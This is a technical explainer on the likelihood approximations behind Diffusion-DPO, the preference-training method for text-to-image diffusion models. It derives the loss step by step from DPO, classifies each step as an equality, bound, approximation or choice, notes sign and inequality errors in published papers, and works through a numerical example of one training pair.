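# The likelihood approximations behind Diffusion-DPO and whether they are sound

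## Preference training and the probability that diffusion models cannot compute

Diffusion-DPO trains a text-to-image model directly on people's choices between two images made for the same prompt. Wallace and colleagues published it in 2024 as an adaptation of direct preference optimization (DPO), a technique for training language models. DPO uses the probabilities that the model assigns to the preferred and rejected outputs. A language model computes these directly, but calculating them is impractical for a diffusion model, the kind of image generator behind Stable Diffusion. Diffusion-DPO therefore substitutes a quantity based on the errors the model makes when it removes noise from an image. How good a substitute this is depends on how diffusion models assign probability to images and how DPO uses those probabilities.

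### How a diffusion model makes an image

A diffusion model pairs a fixed procedure that destroys images with a learned procedure that runs the other way. The fixed part is the noising process, written $q$. It adds Gaussian noise to an image in $T$ small steps, typically about 1,000. If $x_0$ is the clean image, the version after $t$ steps is

$$x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon ,$$

where $\epsilon$ is an array of independent standard Gaussian numbers, one for every number in the image. The factor $\alpha_t$ sets how much of the image survives and $\sigma_t$ how much noise covers it. The schedule starts at $\alpha_0 = 1$, $\sigma_0 = 0$ and ends near $\alpha_T = 0$, $\sigma_T = 1$, where nothing but noise remains. Gaussian steps add up to a Gaussian, so the formula jumps to any noise level at once, without simulating the steps in between. The ratio $\alpha_t^2/\sigma_t^2$, the signal-to-noise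 ratio or SNR, falls steadily along the way. In many systems $x_0$ is a compressed code of the picture rather than its pixels, a design from Rombach and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. The mathematics is the same in both cases.

The learned part starts from pure noise $x_T$ and draws $x_{T-1}$, then $x_{T-2}$, and so on down to a finished image. Each reverse step is a draw from a Gaussian,

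$$p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t) = \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_\theta(x_t, t),\, s_t^2 I\big),$$

whose mean comes from a neural network with parameters $\theta$ and whose variance $s_t^2$ the designer fixes in advance. A single Gaussian describes a reverse step well only if the matching noising step was small. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, trace the long chains, and the slow sampling that comes with them, to this requirement.

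Most networks estimate the noise, $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)$, rather than the mean of the reverse step. Subtracting the scaled noise estimate from $x_t$ and rescaling gives an estimate of the clean image, $\hat{x}_0 = (x_t - \sigma_t \epsilon_\theta)/\alpha_t$, and the mean is a fixed weighted sum of $x_t$ and $\hat{x}_0$. Training is then a regression problem. Each training step takes an image, picks a random $t$, adds known noise $\epsilon$, and penalizes the denoising error $\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\|^2$. Even a perfect network leaves some error, because many clean images could have led to the same $x_t$, and the best possible prediction is the average of the noise over all of them. In a text-to-image model, the network also receives the prompt, $c$, and every probability is conditional on it.

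### Why the probability of an image is out of reach

Call an image together with all its noisier versions, from $x_0$ to $x_T$, a path. The probability of one complete path is easy to compute: it is the density of the starting noise times the densities of the $T$ reverse steps, each of which takes one run of the network. But a great many paths end in the same image, and the probability of the image (strictly, its probability density) is the total over all of them:

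$$p_\theta(x_0) = \int p(x_T) \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t)\; dx_1 \cdots dx_T .$$

A color image of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 numbers. With 1,000 steps, the integral runs over some 786 million variables.

Random sampling does not make the calculation practical. One could run the generator many times and average the probability that each run's last step would produce the image in question. That estimate is correct on average but useless in practice, because nearly every run is heading toward some other image and contributes almost nothing. *Foundations of Diffusion Models in General State Spaces* (Pauline, Höppe and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem for hidden-variable models in general, where only a vanishingly small fraction of the samples matters, so the variance is enormous.

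"Cannot compute" needs a qualification. Every diffusion model has a deterministic version, which replaces the random reverse steps with an ordinary differential equation, and a change-of-variables formula gives the log-probability of an image under this version. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) describes how to solve the equation from the image to the noise while accumulating how much the flow stretches or squeezes the space around the trajectory. For the stochastic version, only a lower bound can be computed. The deterministic version's probability is useful for evaluating a finished model but poorly suited to a training loss. Lai and colleagues point to the heavy computation and to gradients that can vanish or explode as they propagate back through the whole trajectory. The probability also belongs to a slightly different generator, because the two versions are guaranteed to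 agree only when the network's predictions are perfect.

### A lower bound that is computable

Diffusion models train without the exact log-probability because a lower bound on it is cheap. The bound follows from the definition of conditional probability. For any path that ends in $x_0$,

$$p_\theta(x_0) = \frac{p_\theta(x_0, x_1, \ldots, x_T)}{p_\theta(x_1, \ldots, x_T \mid x_0)} .$$

The numerator is the easy path probability. The denominator is the path posterior, the distribution over noisy versions through which the model itself would have produced this image. It is as hard to compute as $p_\theta(x_0)$. Now take logarithms, multiply and divide by the noising probability $q(x_1, \ldots, x_T \mid x_0)$, and average over noisy versions drawn from $q$. The left side does not depend on the noisy versions, so averaging leaves it alone, and the right side splits in two:

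$$\log p_\theta(x_0) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\log \frac{p_\theta(x_{0:T})}{q(x_{1:T} \mid x_0)}\right]}_{\text{ELBO}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\log \frac{q(x_{1:T} \mid x_0)}{p_\theta(x_{1:T} \mid x_0)}\right]}_{\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \text{path posterior})} .$$

The subscripts $0{:}T$ and $1{:}T$ abbreviate the lists of variables. The equation is exact. Its second term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The first term therefore never exceeds the log-probability, so it is called the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. The difference between the log-probability and the ELBO, called the ELBO gap, is the KL divergence of the noising process from the path posterior.

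Suppose a model can reach an image by only two paths, with probabilities 0.08 and 0.02. The image then has probability 0.10, with a natural log of −2.30, and the path posterior gives the two paths weights of 0.8 and 0.2. If the noising process uses both paths equally often, the ELBO is the average of log(0.08/0.5) and log(0.02/0.5), or −2.53. This is 0.22 below the true log-probability, and the gap would close if the noising process also split 80 to 20. In a real diffusion model, the noising process is fixed and the path posterior shifts with every update of $\theta$. A training step can therefore raise the ELBO by making the image more probable, by narrowing the gap, or both, and we can't tell which from the ELBO alone.

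What makes the ELBO cheap is its form for Gaussian steps. It breaks into one term for each noise level plus two end terms: one compares $x_T$ with pure noise and contains nothing trainable, and the other concerns the last step to the clean image and is usually small enough to neglect. The term for level $t$ compares two Gaussians, the model's reverse step and the reverse step one would take if one knew $x_0$. With equal variances, their divergence is the squared distance between their means divided by $2 s_t^2$. The means differ only through the noise estimate, so each term becomes a denoising error with a weight:

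$$\text{ELBO}(x_0) = -\sum_{t=2}^{T} w_t\, \mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\|^2 + \text{end terms}, \qquad w_t = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mathrm{SNR}(t-1)}{\mathrm{SNR}(t)} - 1\right).$$

In *Variational Diffusion Models*, Kingma, Salimans and colleagues (2021) showed that the bound reduces to a short expression in the signal-to-noise ratio. *V-GRPO* (2026) uses the limit of infinitely many steps, where the weight is half the rate at which the logarithm of that ratio falls. A single run of the network, with one random noise level and one random draw of noise, gives an unbiased estimate of the sum. Ordinary training usually drops the weights $w_t$ and counts every noise level equally, so the usual denoising loss differs from the ELBO in its weighting.

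### Direct preference optimization

Before DPO, developers usually trained language models to follow human preferences with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They fitted a separate reward model to people's choices, then adjusted the language model by trial and error to score well on it. Rafailov and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a single logistic loss on the preference pairs can replace both stages.

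The starting point is a model of how people choose. Bradley and Terry proposed it in 1952 for paired comparisons. Each output $x$ for a prompt $c$ has a hidden score, the reward $r(c, x)$, and the chance that a person prefers the winner $x^w$ to the loser $x^l$ depends only on the difference of their scores:

$$P(x^w \text{ beats } x^l \mid c) = \sigma\big(r(c, x^w) - r(c, x^l)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}} .$$

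Two outputs with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring output's chance to 73 percent, and a lead of two raises it to 88 percent. Adding the same amount to the score of every output for a prompt does not change these probabilities, and the derivation depends on this property.

The second ingredient is the goal of the reinforcement learning stage. The trained model $p_\theta$ should earn a high average reward without drifting far from the reference model $p_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model as it was before preference training. A KL penalty with strength $\beta$ expresses the second wish:

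$$\max_{p_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}\big[r(c, x)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}\big) .$$

Without the penalty, the best strategy would be to produce the single highest-scoring output every time, including any output that scores well only because the reward model is wrong about it. With it, the problem has an exact solution. Define

$$p^*(x \mid c) = \frac{1}{Z(c)}\, p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)\, \exp\!\big(r(c, x)/\beta\big),$$

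where $Z(c)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Regrouping terms turns the objective into $\beta \log Z(c) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p^*)$. The first part does not depend on $p_\theta$ and the second is largest, at zero, when $p_\theta = p^*$. The optimal model is thus the reference model with each output's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. A small $\beta$ makes the scaling sharp: the model moves far from the reference, loses variety and becomes more prone to exploit flaws in the reward. A large $\beta$ keeps it close to where it started, with smaller gains.

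The formula for $p^*$ is no recipe by itself, because $Z(c)$ is a sum over every possible output. DPO turns it around. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(c, x) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(x \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)} + \beta \log Z(c) .$$

Any model $p_\theta$ that covers no outputs beyond the reference model's range is the optimum for some reward, namely the one this equation assigns to it. Fitting that implied reward to people's choices therefore trains the model at the same time. In the Bradley–Terry formula only the difference between winner and loser counts, and $\beta \log Z(c)$, which is the same for both, cancels. What remains is the true margin, the winner's log-probability ratio minus the loser's,

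$$m_\theta = \log \frac{p_\theta(x^w \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^w \mid c)} - \log \frac{p_\theta(x^l \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^l \mid c)} ,$$

and the DPO loss is the negative log-probability of the choice that the person actually made, averaged over the pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\big[\log \sigma(\beta\, m_\theta)\big] .$$

Training starts with $p_\theta = p_{\text{ref}}$, so every margin $m_\theta$ is zero and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Each update raises the winner's log-probability and lowers the loser's, with a weight proportional to $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m_\theta)$. This weight is large for pairs in the wrong order and shrinks once the winner is well ahead. The KL penalty no longer appears as a separate term; according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), it acts through the reference model.

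In the loss, $\beta$ also determines how much confidence a given log-probability margin represents. With $\beta = 0.1$, a margin of 20 corresponds to 88 percent confidence in the choice, and with $\beta = 1$ a margin of 2 is enough. This scale does not carry over to Diffusion-DPO, where the effective coefficient multiplies differences of denoising errors instead of log-probabilities. *Linear-DPO* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives 2,500 as an example of that coefficient, far above the usual range for language models, and connects its size to volatile updates and to learning rates as low as $10^{-8}$.

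### Four missing numbers

For every pair, the DPO loss calls for four log-probabilities: winner and loser, each under the trained model and under the reference. For a language model this is routine. It writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and computes an explicit probability for each token given the ones before it. The probability of a whole answer $y$ is the product of these, so

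$$\log p_\theta(y \mid c) = \sum_{i} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1}, c) .$$

An autoregressive language model has no hidden variables to sum over, since the finished text contains every choice the model made. *From Classical Probabilistic Latent Variable Models to Modern Generative AI* (2025) likewise notes that autoregressive models have an exact log-likelihood, while diffusion models optimize a variational lower bound. One pass of the network over a finished answer gives the sum of its token log-probabilities, along with the gradients needed for training.

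A finished image does not record the noisy versions that led to it, so each of the four log-probabilities in the DPO loss requires an integral over all the paths that might have produced the image. The evidence lower bound (ELBO) is the obvious substitute because it is differentiable, takes little compute and is already used in ordinary training. Raising the bound is safe there because the log-probability can never fall below it. The DPO loss, however, uses differences between log-probabilities and pushes the losing image's log-probability down, and lowering a lower bound does not guarantee that the log-probability falls. The substitution would leave the margin unchanged if the four gaps between log-probability and ELBO cancelled, but the identity that defines the gaps gives no reason why they should. The remaining questions are what to use in place of the log-probability and how far the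 resulting margin can differ from the true one before the model learns something other than what people chose.

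## How the Diffusion-DPO loss is derived

It takes eight steps to get from the DPO loss to a formula with four denoising errors. Some steps are exact, and others replace one quantity with another. Wallace and colleagues published the original derivation. Of the later papers that restate it, *Linear-DPO* (Li and colleagues) does so most fully, in an appendix that writes out nearly every line from the path probabilities to the squared errors. *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision* (Kim, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) also covers the opening steps, which apply the reward and the penalty to paths instead of images.

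| Step | What happens | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The reward moves from images to paths | Choice |
| 2 | A KL penalty on paths replaces the smaller KL penalty on images | Bound |
| 3 | The path reward enters the Bradley–Terry formula, giving a path-level DPO loss | Equality, given steps 1 and 2 |
| 4 | The path ratio splits into single steps | Equality |
| 5 | The noising process takes the place of the path posterior | Approximation |
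| 6 | Jensen's inequality moves the averages over timestep and noisy image outside the log-sigmoid | Bound |
| 7 | Gaussian KL terms become denoising errors | Equality |
| 8 | A constant replaces the timestep weight | Choice |

An equality rewrites an expression without changing its value. A bound replaces a quantity with one that is never smaller, or with one that is never larger. An approximation replaces a quantity with one that could be smaller or larger, and a choice is a decision that the mathematics does not determine.

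### From images to paths (steps 1 to 3)

In ordinary DPO, the reward $r(c, x_0)$ belongs to a finished image. Step 1 adds a reward $R(c, x_{0:T})$ for a whole path and ties it to the image's reward, which must equal the average of $R$ over the path posterior:

$$r(c, x_0) = \mathbb{E}_{p_\theta(x_{1:T} \mid x_0, c)}\big[R(c, x_{0:T})\big].$$

Defining an image's reward as the average of a path reward $R$ is a modelling choice, because people judged only finished images. A suitable $R$ always exists, since every path can be given the reward of its final image. But many other functions have the same averages, and the preference pairs give no basis for choosing among them. The average is also over the path posterior of the model being trained, so unless $R$ is the same for all paths to an image, the image's reward changes with $\theta$ even though people's preferences stay the same.

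Step 2 moves the KL penalty to paths as well. The chain rule for KL divergence shows what this adds:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_{0:T}) \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}(x_{0:T})\big) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_0) \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}(x_0)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{x_0 \sim p_\theta}\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_{1:T} \mid x_0) \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}(x_{1:T} \mid x_0)\big).$$

(From here on, the formulas omit the prompt $c$ where it isn't needed.) The last term is never negative, so the path penalty is an upper bound on the image penalty. The term is positive when two models have the same distribution over images but reach them through different noisy versions. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025), from a different group than *Linear-DPO*, also describes the path penalty as an upper bound. It starts from the same path-level problem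 but trains with another loss.

The larger penalty does not change the optimum if the model can represent any path distribution and $R$ depends only on the final image. The best path distribution is $p_{\text{ref}}(x_{0:T}) \exp(R/\beta)/Z$, which in this case has the same path posterior as the reference model. The extra term is therefore zero, and summing over paths gives the optimum of ordinary DPO. A real network can usually only approximate this distribution, because its reverse steps must be Gaussian and its starting noise has a fixed distribution.

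Step 3 repeats the DPO argument with paths. Solving the formula for the reward gives $R = \beta \log\big(p^*(x_{0:T})/p_{\text{ref}}(x_{0:T})\big) + \beta \log Z$. Averaging over the path posterior turns this into the image's reward, and in the Bradley–Terry formula $\beta \log Z$ cancels between winner and loser. The loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{path}} = -\log \sigma\!\left( \beta\, \mathbb{E}\!\left[ \log \frac{p_\theta(x^w_{0:T})}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^w_{0:T})} - \log \frac{p_\theta(x^l_{0:T})}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^l_{0:T})} \right] \right),$$

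where the average runs over noisy versions of the winner drawn from $p_\theta(x_{1:T} \mid x^w_0)$ and of the loser drawn from $p_\theta(x_{1:T} \mid x^l_0)$. The average sits inside the log-sigmoid, which matters for step 6.

Given steps 1 and 2, this is exact. It is still not the DPO loss for images, because the average log ratio over paths is larger than the log ratio of the image probabilities:

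$$\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta(x_{1:T} \mid x_0)}\!\left[\log \frac{p_\theta(x_{0:T})}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{0:T})}\right] = \log \frac{p_\theta(x_0)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_0)} + \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_{1:T} \mid x_0) \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}(x_{1:T} \mid x_0)\big).$$

In the earlier example, the model reaches an image by only two paths, with probabilities 0.08 and 0.02. If the reference model gives each path 0.05, both models give the image a probability of 0.10, and the true log ratio is zero. The path posterior weights the paths 80 to 20, so the average in step 3 is $0.8 \log 1.6 + 0.2 \log 0.4$, or 0.19, all of which is the KL term. The KL terms cancel in the margin if they are equal for the winner and the loser, but the derivation doesn't guarantee that they are.

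Training directly on $\mathcal{L}_{\text{path}}$ is impractical. The average is over paths that end in one particular image, but the generator starts from noise and can end in any image, and there is no general formula for sampling only the paths that end in the right one. The distribution of those paths also depends on $\theta$, so the gradient has to account for changes in the sampling as well as in the log ratios. Even if the paths were available, computing one margin with 1,000 steps would take 4,000 network evaluations, 1,000 for each of the two images under each of the two models.

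### Single steps and the noising process (steps 4 and 5)

Both models start from the same noise, so its density cancels in the ratio of path probabilities and only the reverse steps remain. Taking logarithms gives step 4:

$$\log \frac{p_\theta(x_{0:T})}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{0:T})} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t, \qquad \ell_t = \log \frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1} \mid x_t)} .$$

This is an equality for every path. Its use is that each term involves only two neighboring noise levels.

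In step 5, Diffusion-DPO keeps the sum but draws the paths from the noising process $q(x_{1:T} \mid x_0)$ instead of the path posterior. This solves the sampling problem because $q$ can produce the noisy image at any level in a single operation. The sampling distribution also no longer depends on $\theta$, so the gradient passes only through the log ratios.

The evidence lower bound (ELBO) enters the derivation here. The density of $q$ appears in the ELBO of both models and cancels in their difference, so for each image

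$$\mathbb{E}_{q(x_{1:T} \mid x_0)}\!\left[\log \frac{p_\theta(x_{0:T})}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{0:T})}\right] = \text{ELBO}_\theta(x_0) - \text{ELBO}_{\text{ref}}(x_0).$$

After step 5, the margin inside the log-sigmoid is the winner's gain in ELBO over the reference minus the loser's gain. Substituting ELBOs directly for the four missing log-probabilities gives the same expression, so the derivation through path rewards adds only a justification.

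The swap is exact if the noising process matches the trained model's path posterior. *DiPOD* (2026), a work on policy optimization for diffusion models, gives the same condition for a tight ELBO. The two distributions differ in the two-path example. If the noising process uses both paths equally often, the average log ratio becomes $0.5 \log 1.6 + 0.5 \log 0.4$, or −0.22, compared with 0.19 under the path posterior and zero from the image's true probabilities. Since the swap can move the average either way, and the loser enters the margin with a minus sign, step 5 gives neither an upper nor a lower bound.

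At the start of training, replacing the path posterior with the noising process does not change the value of the loss, because the trained model still equals the reference and every $\ell_t$ is zero. But it can change the gradient. With the path posterior, the first update would follow the gradient of each image's log-probability, whereas with the noising process it follows the gradient of the ELBO. These gradients differ whenever the ELBO gap changes with $\theta$.

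Kim and colleagues' main criticism is of this step. They point out that the noisy versions in the loss are made by adding noise to the finished winner and loser, so they do not reflect the denoising path the model takes when it generates an image.

### Taking the averages outside (step 6)

After step 5, the loss has the form $-\log \sigma(\beta \sum_t \mathbb{E}_q[\cdots])$. Evaluating it exactly would require all $T$ timesteps and an average over many noise draws at each. Stochastic training uses only a few random draws at a time. That gives an unbiased estimate of a plain average, but here the average is inside the log-sigmoid. Because the log-sigmoid is nonlinear, applying it to a single random draw gives a biased estimate of the loss.

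The remedy has two parts. A sum over $T$ timesteps equals $T$ times the average over a timestep drawn uniformly at random, and this is where the factor $T$ comes from: a single step, scaled up, represents the whole path. Jensen's inequality then moves the averages out. It holds for any convex function, and $-\log \sigma(u) = \log(1 + e^{-u})$ is convex everywhere, so

$$-\log \sigma\!\Big(\beta T\, \mathbb{E}_{t,\, x_t^w,\, x_t^l}\big[\Delta_t\big]\Big) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{t,\, x_t^w,\, x_t^l}\big[-\log \sigma(\beta T \Delta_t)\big], \qquad \Delta_t = \mathbb{E}_q\big[\ell_t^w\big] - \mathbb{E}_q\big[\ell_t^l\big].$$

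The averages in $\Delta_t$ are only over $x_{t-1}$, with $x_t$ and the clean image held fixed. They stay inside the log-sigmoid because we can compute them exactly in step 7. All the other averages are now outside it, so one random timestep and one draw of noise per image give an unbiased estimate of the right-hand side.

Other preference losses are not necessarily convex. The loss in *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization* is convex only on an interval whose width depends on a smoothing constant. Its derivation has to assume that the interval is wide enough and that training keeps the margin within it.

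The averages for the winner and the loser enter the margin separately, so the inequality holds whether the two images receive the same noise or independent noise. *Linear-DPO* and Kim and colleagues write separate noises $\epsilon^w$ and $\epsilon^l$, while Park, Yun and colleagues (2024) write one $\epsilon$ for both in *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models*, which uses Diffusion-DPO to remove unsafe content from an image generator. This choice can change the value of the right-hand side, because it affects how much $\Delta_t$ varies from draw to draw.

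### From Gaussian steps to denoising errors (steps 7 and 8)

What remains is the average of $\ell_t$ over $x_{t-1}$. Write $q_t$ for the reverse step one would take if one knew the clean image, and $p_{\theta,t}$ and $p_{\text{ref},t}$ for the reverse steps of the two models. Adding and subtracting $\log q_t$ turns the average into a difference of two KL divergences:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q_t}[\ell_t] = \mathrm{KL}(q_t \,\|\, p_{\text{ref},t}) - \mathrm{KL}(q_t \,\|\, p_{\theta,t}).$$

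*Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020) uses the same comparison in its training bound and notes that $q_t$ is tractable when $x_0$ is given. In preference training, $x_0$ is always given because it is an image from the dataset.

All three distributions are Gaussian. *Linear-DPO* assumes that they share one variance, but a weaker condition is enough. If only the trained and the reference model share their fixed variance, the remaining terms are the same in both divergences and cancel in the subtraction. As in the ELBO, what is left is a weighted denoising error for each model:

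$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[\ell_t\big] = w_t \Big( \|\epsilon - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t, t)\|^2 - \|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\|^2 \Big).$$

The result is positive when the trained model predicts the noise better than the reference. No average over $\epsilon$ remains, because $x_t$ and $x_0$ together determine $\epsilon$. The final reverse step, from $x_1$ to the clean image $x_0$, needs separate treatment because $x_0$ is its outcome, but it also reduces to a squared error if the model uses a Gaussian for that step.

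The factor $w_t$ is the timestep weight from the ELBO. In continuous time, *Linear-DPO* derives it as $g^2(t)/(2\sigma_t^2)$, where $g^2(t)$ is the variance of the noise added per unit time. This agrees with the ELBO's weight in the limit of infinitely many steps.

After step 7, the loss still contains the product $\beta T w_t$, which varies with the noise level. Step 8 replaces this product with a constant $B$, here called the scale. The derivation does not require this replacement, which follows the custom of dropping the weights in ordinary diffusion training. Using a constant changes how much each noise level contributes to the loss. Kim and colleagues remark that every term receives the same weight in practice, and Park and colleagues remark that practitioners often treat the weight as a constant.

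The papers absorb the constants in different ways, so the same letter can stand for different quantities. In the final formula of Kim and colleagues, $\beta$ appears without $T$ or a weight. *Linear-DPO* keeps $\beta T \lambda(t)$ and treats $\lambda(t)$ as constant. *Aligning Protein Conformation Ensemble Generation with Physical Feedback* (2025), which applies the method to a generator of protein structures, multiplies its scale by $T$ and calls the product $T$ as well.

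### Two orders for steps 5 and 6

The eight steps above first replace the model's path posterior with the noising process, then apply Jensen's inequality. *Linear-DPO* and Kim and colleagues follow the same order. So does *Forward KL Regularized Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Policies* (2024), which adapts the loss to diffusion models that act as control policies. It marks the replacement with an approximation sign, then moves the averages over $t$ and the noisy sample outside the convex function. Park and colleagues apply Jensen's inequality first, while the paths still come from the model's path posterior, and then substitute the noising process. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization* also uses this second order, for its own loss. The protein paper likewise introduces the noising process only after writing down an ELBO objective.

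Both routes end in the same formula. What differs is the quantity that the inequality refers to. Write $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ELBO}}$ for the loss with ELBO differences inside the log-sigmoid, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{post}}$ for the loss with the averages outside but still over the path posterior, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{step}}$ for the loss at the end of step 7. The two chains are

$$\text{noising process first:}\quad \mathcal{L}_{\text{path}} \approx \mathcal{L}_{\text{ELBO}} \le \mathcal{L}_{\text{step}},$$

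$$\text{Jensen first:}\quad \mathcal{L}_{\text{path}} \le \mathcal{L}_{\text{post}} \approx \mathcal{L}_{\text{step}}.$$

If the derivation substitutes the noising process before applying Jensen's inequality, the computable loss is a true upper bound on the loss built from ELBO differences rather than on the path-level loss. Applying Jensen's inequality first gives a true upper bound on the path-level loss, but that bound cannot be computed, and the formula used in training only approximates it. Neither order proves that $\mathcal{L}_{\text{step}}$ is at least as large as $\mathcal{L}_{\text{path}}$.

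The notation in the papers can hide this. Park and colleagues mark the swap as an approximation when they make it, but in the next line and in their final result, they write that the Diffusion-DPO loss is less than or equal to an expression that already contains the noising process. Kim and colleagues use one symbol for the loss before and after the swap, which also makes the inequality seem to hold after the swap. *Linear-DPO* defines its loss only after the swap, so its inequality is correct as written.

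The order also affects step 7. Park and colleagues move the average over the entire path, including $x_{t-1}$, outside the log-sigmoid. To obtain KL divergences, they then move the average over $x_{t-1}$ back inside and write this step as an equality. The equals sign is wrong because, by the same inequality, moving an average inside a convex function either lowers the result or leaves it unchanged. *Linear-DPO* avoids this error because it never moves the average over $x_{t-1}$ outside. The error doesn't affect the final formula, which the direct route in step 6 reaches without the faulty step.

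### The loss and the training step

With the constant weight in place, the Diffusion-DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Diffusion-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\hat{m})\big], \qquad \hat{m} = -B\,\big(d^w - d^l\big),$$

$$d^w = \|\epsilon^w - \epsilon_\theta(x_t^w, t, c)\|^2 - \|\epsilon^w - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t^w, t, c)\|^2,$$

$$d^l = \|\epsilon^l - \epsilon_\theta(x_t^l, t, c)\|^2 - \|\epsilon^l - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t^l, t, c)\|^2 .$$

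The average is over preference pairs, timesteps and noise. The surrogate margin $\hat{m}$, which includes the scale $B$, replaces the scaled true margin $\beta m_\theta$ in the DPO loss. It is positive when the trained model has improved on the reference more for the winner than for the loser.

Some printed versions contain sign errors. Park and colleagues' result has a plus sign before the loser's reference error where there should be a minus. *Linear-DPO* has the wrong sign on both reference terms in an intermediate line, although its final formula is right. Such errors can be caught by checking that the margin is zero for every pair when the trained model equals the reference.

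One training step goes as follows.

1. Take a prompt with its winner and loser from the dataset.
2. Draw one timestep $t$ uniformly at random, draw noise for each image, and form the noisy images $x_t^w$ and $x_t^l$.
3. Run the trained model and the frozen reference model on both noisy images.
4. Compute the four denoising errors, the surrogate margin and the loss.
5. Send the gradient back through the trained model's two runs and update $\theta$.

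This takes four network runs instead of the 4,000 that the path-level margin would need. The algorithm in *Linear-DPO* has the same structure, except that it uses a modified loss and a reference model that slowly follows the trained one.

The gradient resembles that of ordinary diffusion training:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{Diffusion-DPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[ B\,\sigma(-\hat{m})\, \nabla_\theta \Big( \|\epsilon^w - \epsilon_\theta(x_t^w, t, c)\|^2 - \|\epsilon^l - \epsilon_\theta(x_t^l, t, c)\|^2 \Big) \Big].$$

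*Linear-DPO* interprets this as weighted fine-tuning, with gradient descent on the winner's denoising error and gradient ascent on the loser's. The reference model affects only the weight $B\,\sigma(-\hat{m})$, which has the same role as the corresponding weight in ordinary DPO.

*Linear-DPO* also extends the derivation to flow-matching models such as Stable Diffusion 3. These models learn a velocity that carries noise to an image along a deterministic equation, so a reverse step has no probability density and step 4 has nothing to work with. Li and colleagues first replace the equation with a random process that has the same distribution at every noise level. The remaining steps then go through, with squared errors in the velocity instead of the noise. For the common straight-line schedule, with $t$ running from 0 to 1, the weight on the velocity errors becomes

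$$\frac{1}{2g^2(t)}\left(1 + \frac{g^2(t)(1-t)}{2t}\right)^2 .$$

Here $g(t)$ is the amount of randomness in the substitute process. The distributions match for any $g(t)$, so the derivation gives a different weight for each choice of $g(t)$. Using a constant weight also hides the freedom to choose $g(t)$.

### One pair in numbers

Suppose the scale is 2,500 and a training step draws a timestep and noise for a pair. Each error in this example is an average over all the numbers in the image's compressed code.

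| | Trained model | Reference model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | 0.1000 | 0.1004 | −0.0004 |
| Loser | 0.1203 | 0.1200 | +0.0003 |

The trained model is slightly better than the reference at denoising the winner and slightly worse at denoising the loser. The surrogate margin is $-2{,}500 \times (-0.0004 - 0.0003)$, or 1.75. The sigmoid of 1.75 is 0.85. In this loss, that number represents the model's probability for the choice the person made. The loss is $-\log 0.85$, or about 0.16, compared with 0.69 before training, when the margin was zero.

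This results from tiny changes in the errors. The winner's has fallen by 0.4 percent and the loser's has risen by 0.25 percent. A further change of 0.0001 in any one of the four errors would move the margin by 0.25. The weight on the gradient has dropped from 1,250 at the start of training to about 370.

The same pair can give a very different loss at another timestep. Suppose a second draw gives the winner an error of 0.0500, against the reference's 0.0499, and the loser an error of 0.0610, against the reference's 0.0611. Both differences now have the wrong sign, so the margin is −0.5 and the loss is 0.97. The average loss over the two draws is 0.57. If the margins were averaged inside the log-sigmoid, as they are before step 6, the average margin of 0.625 would give a loss of 0.43. The difference of 0.14 is the Jensen gap for these two draws.

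### Summed or averaged errors

The published formulas write each denoising error as a squared norm, $\|\cdot\|^2$, which is a sum over all the numbers in the image or its code. The derivation requires this sum because the log-probability of an image is a sum of contributions from each number. The worked pair uses averages instead. Stable Diffusion 1.5's code for a 512-by-512 image contains 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers, so an average error of 0.1000 corresponds to a sum of about 1,638.

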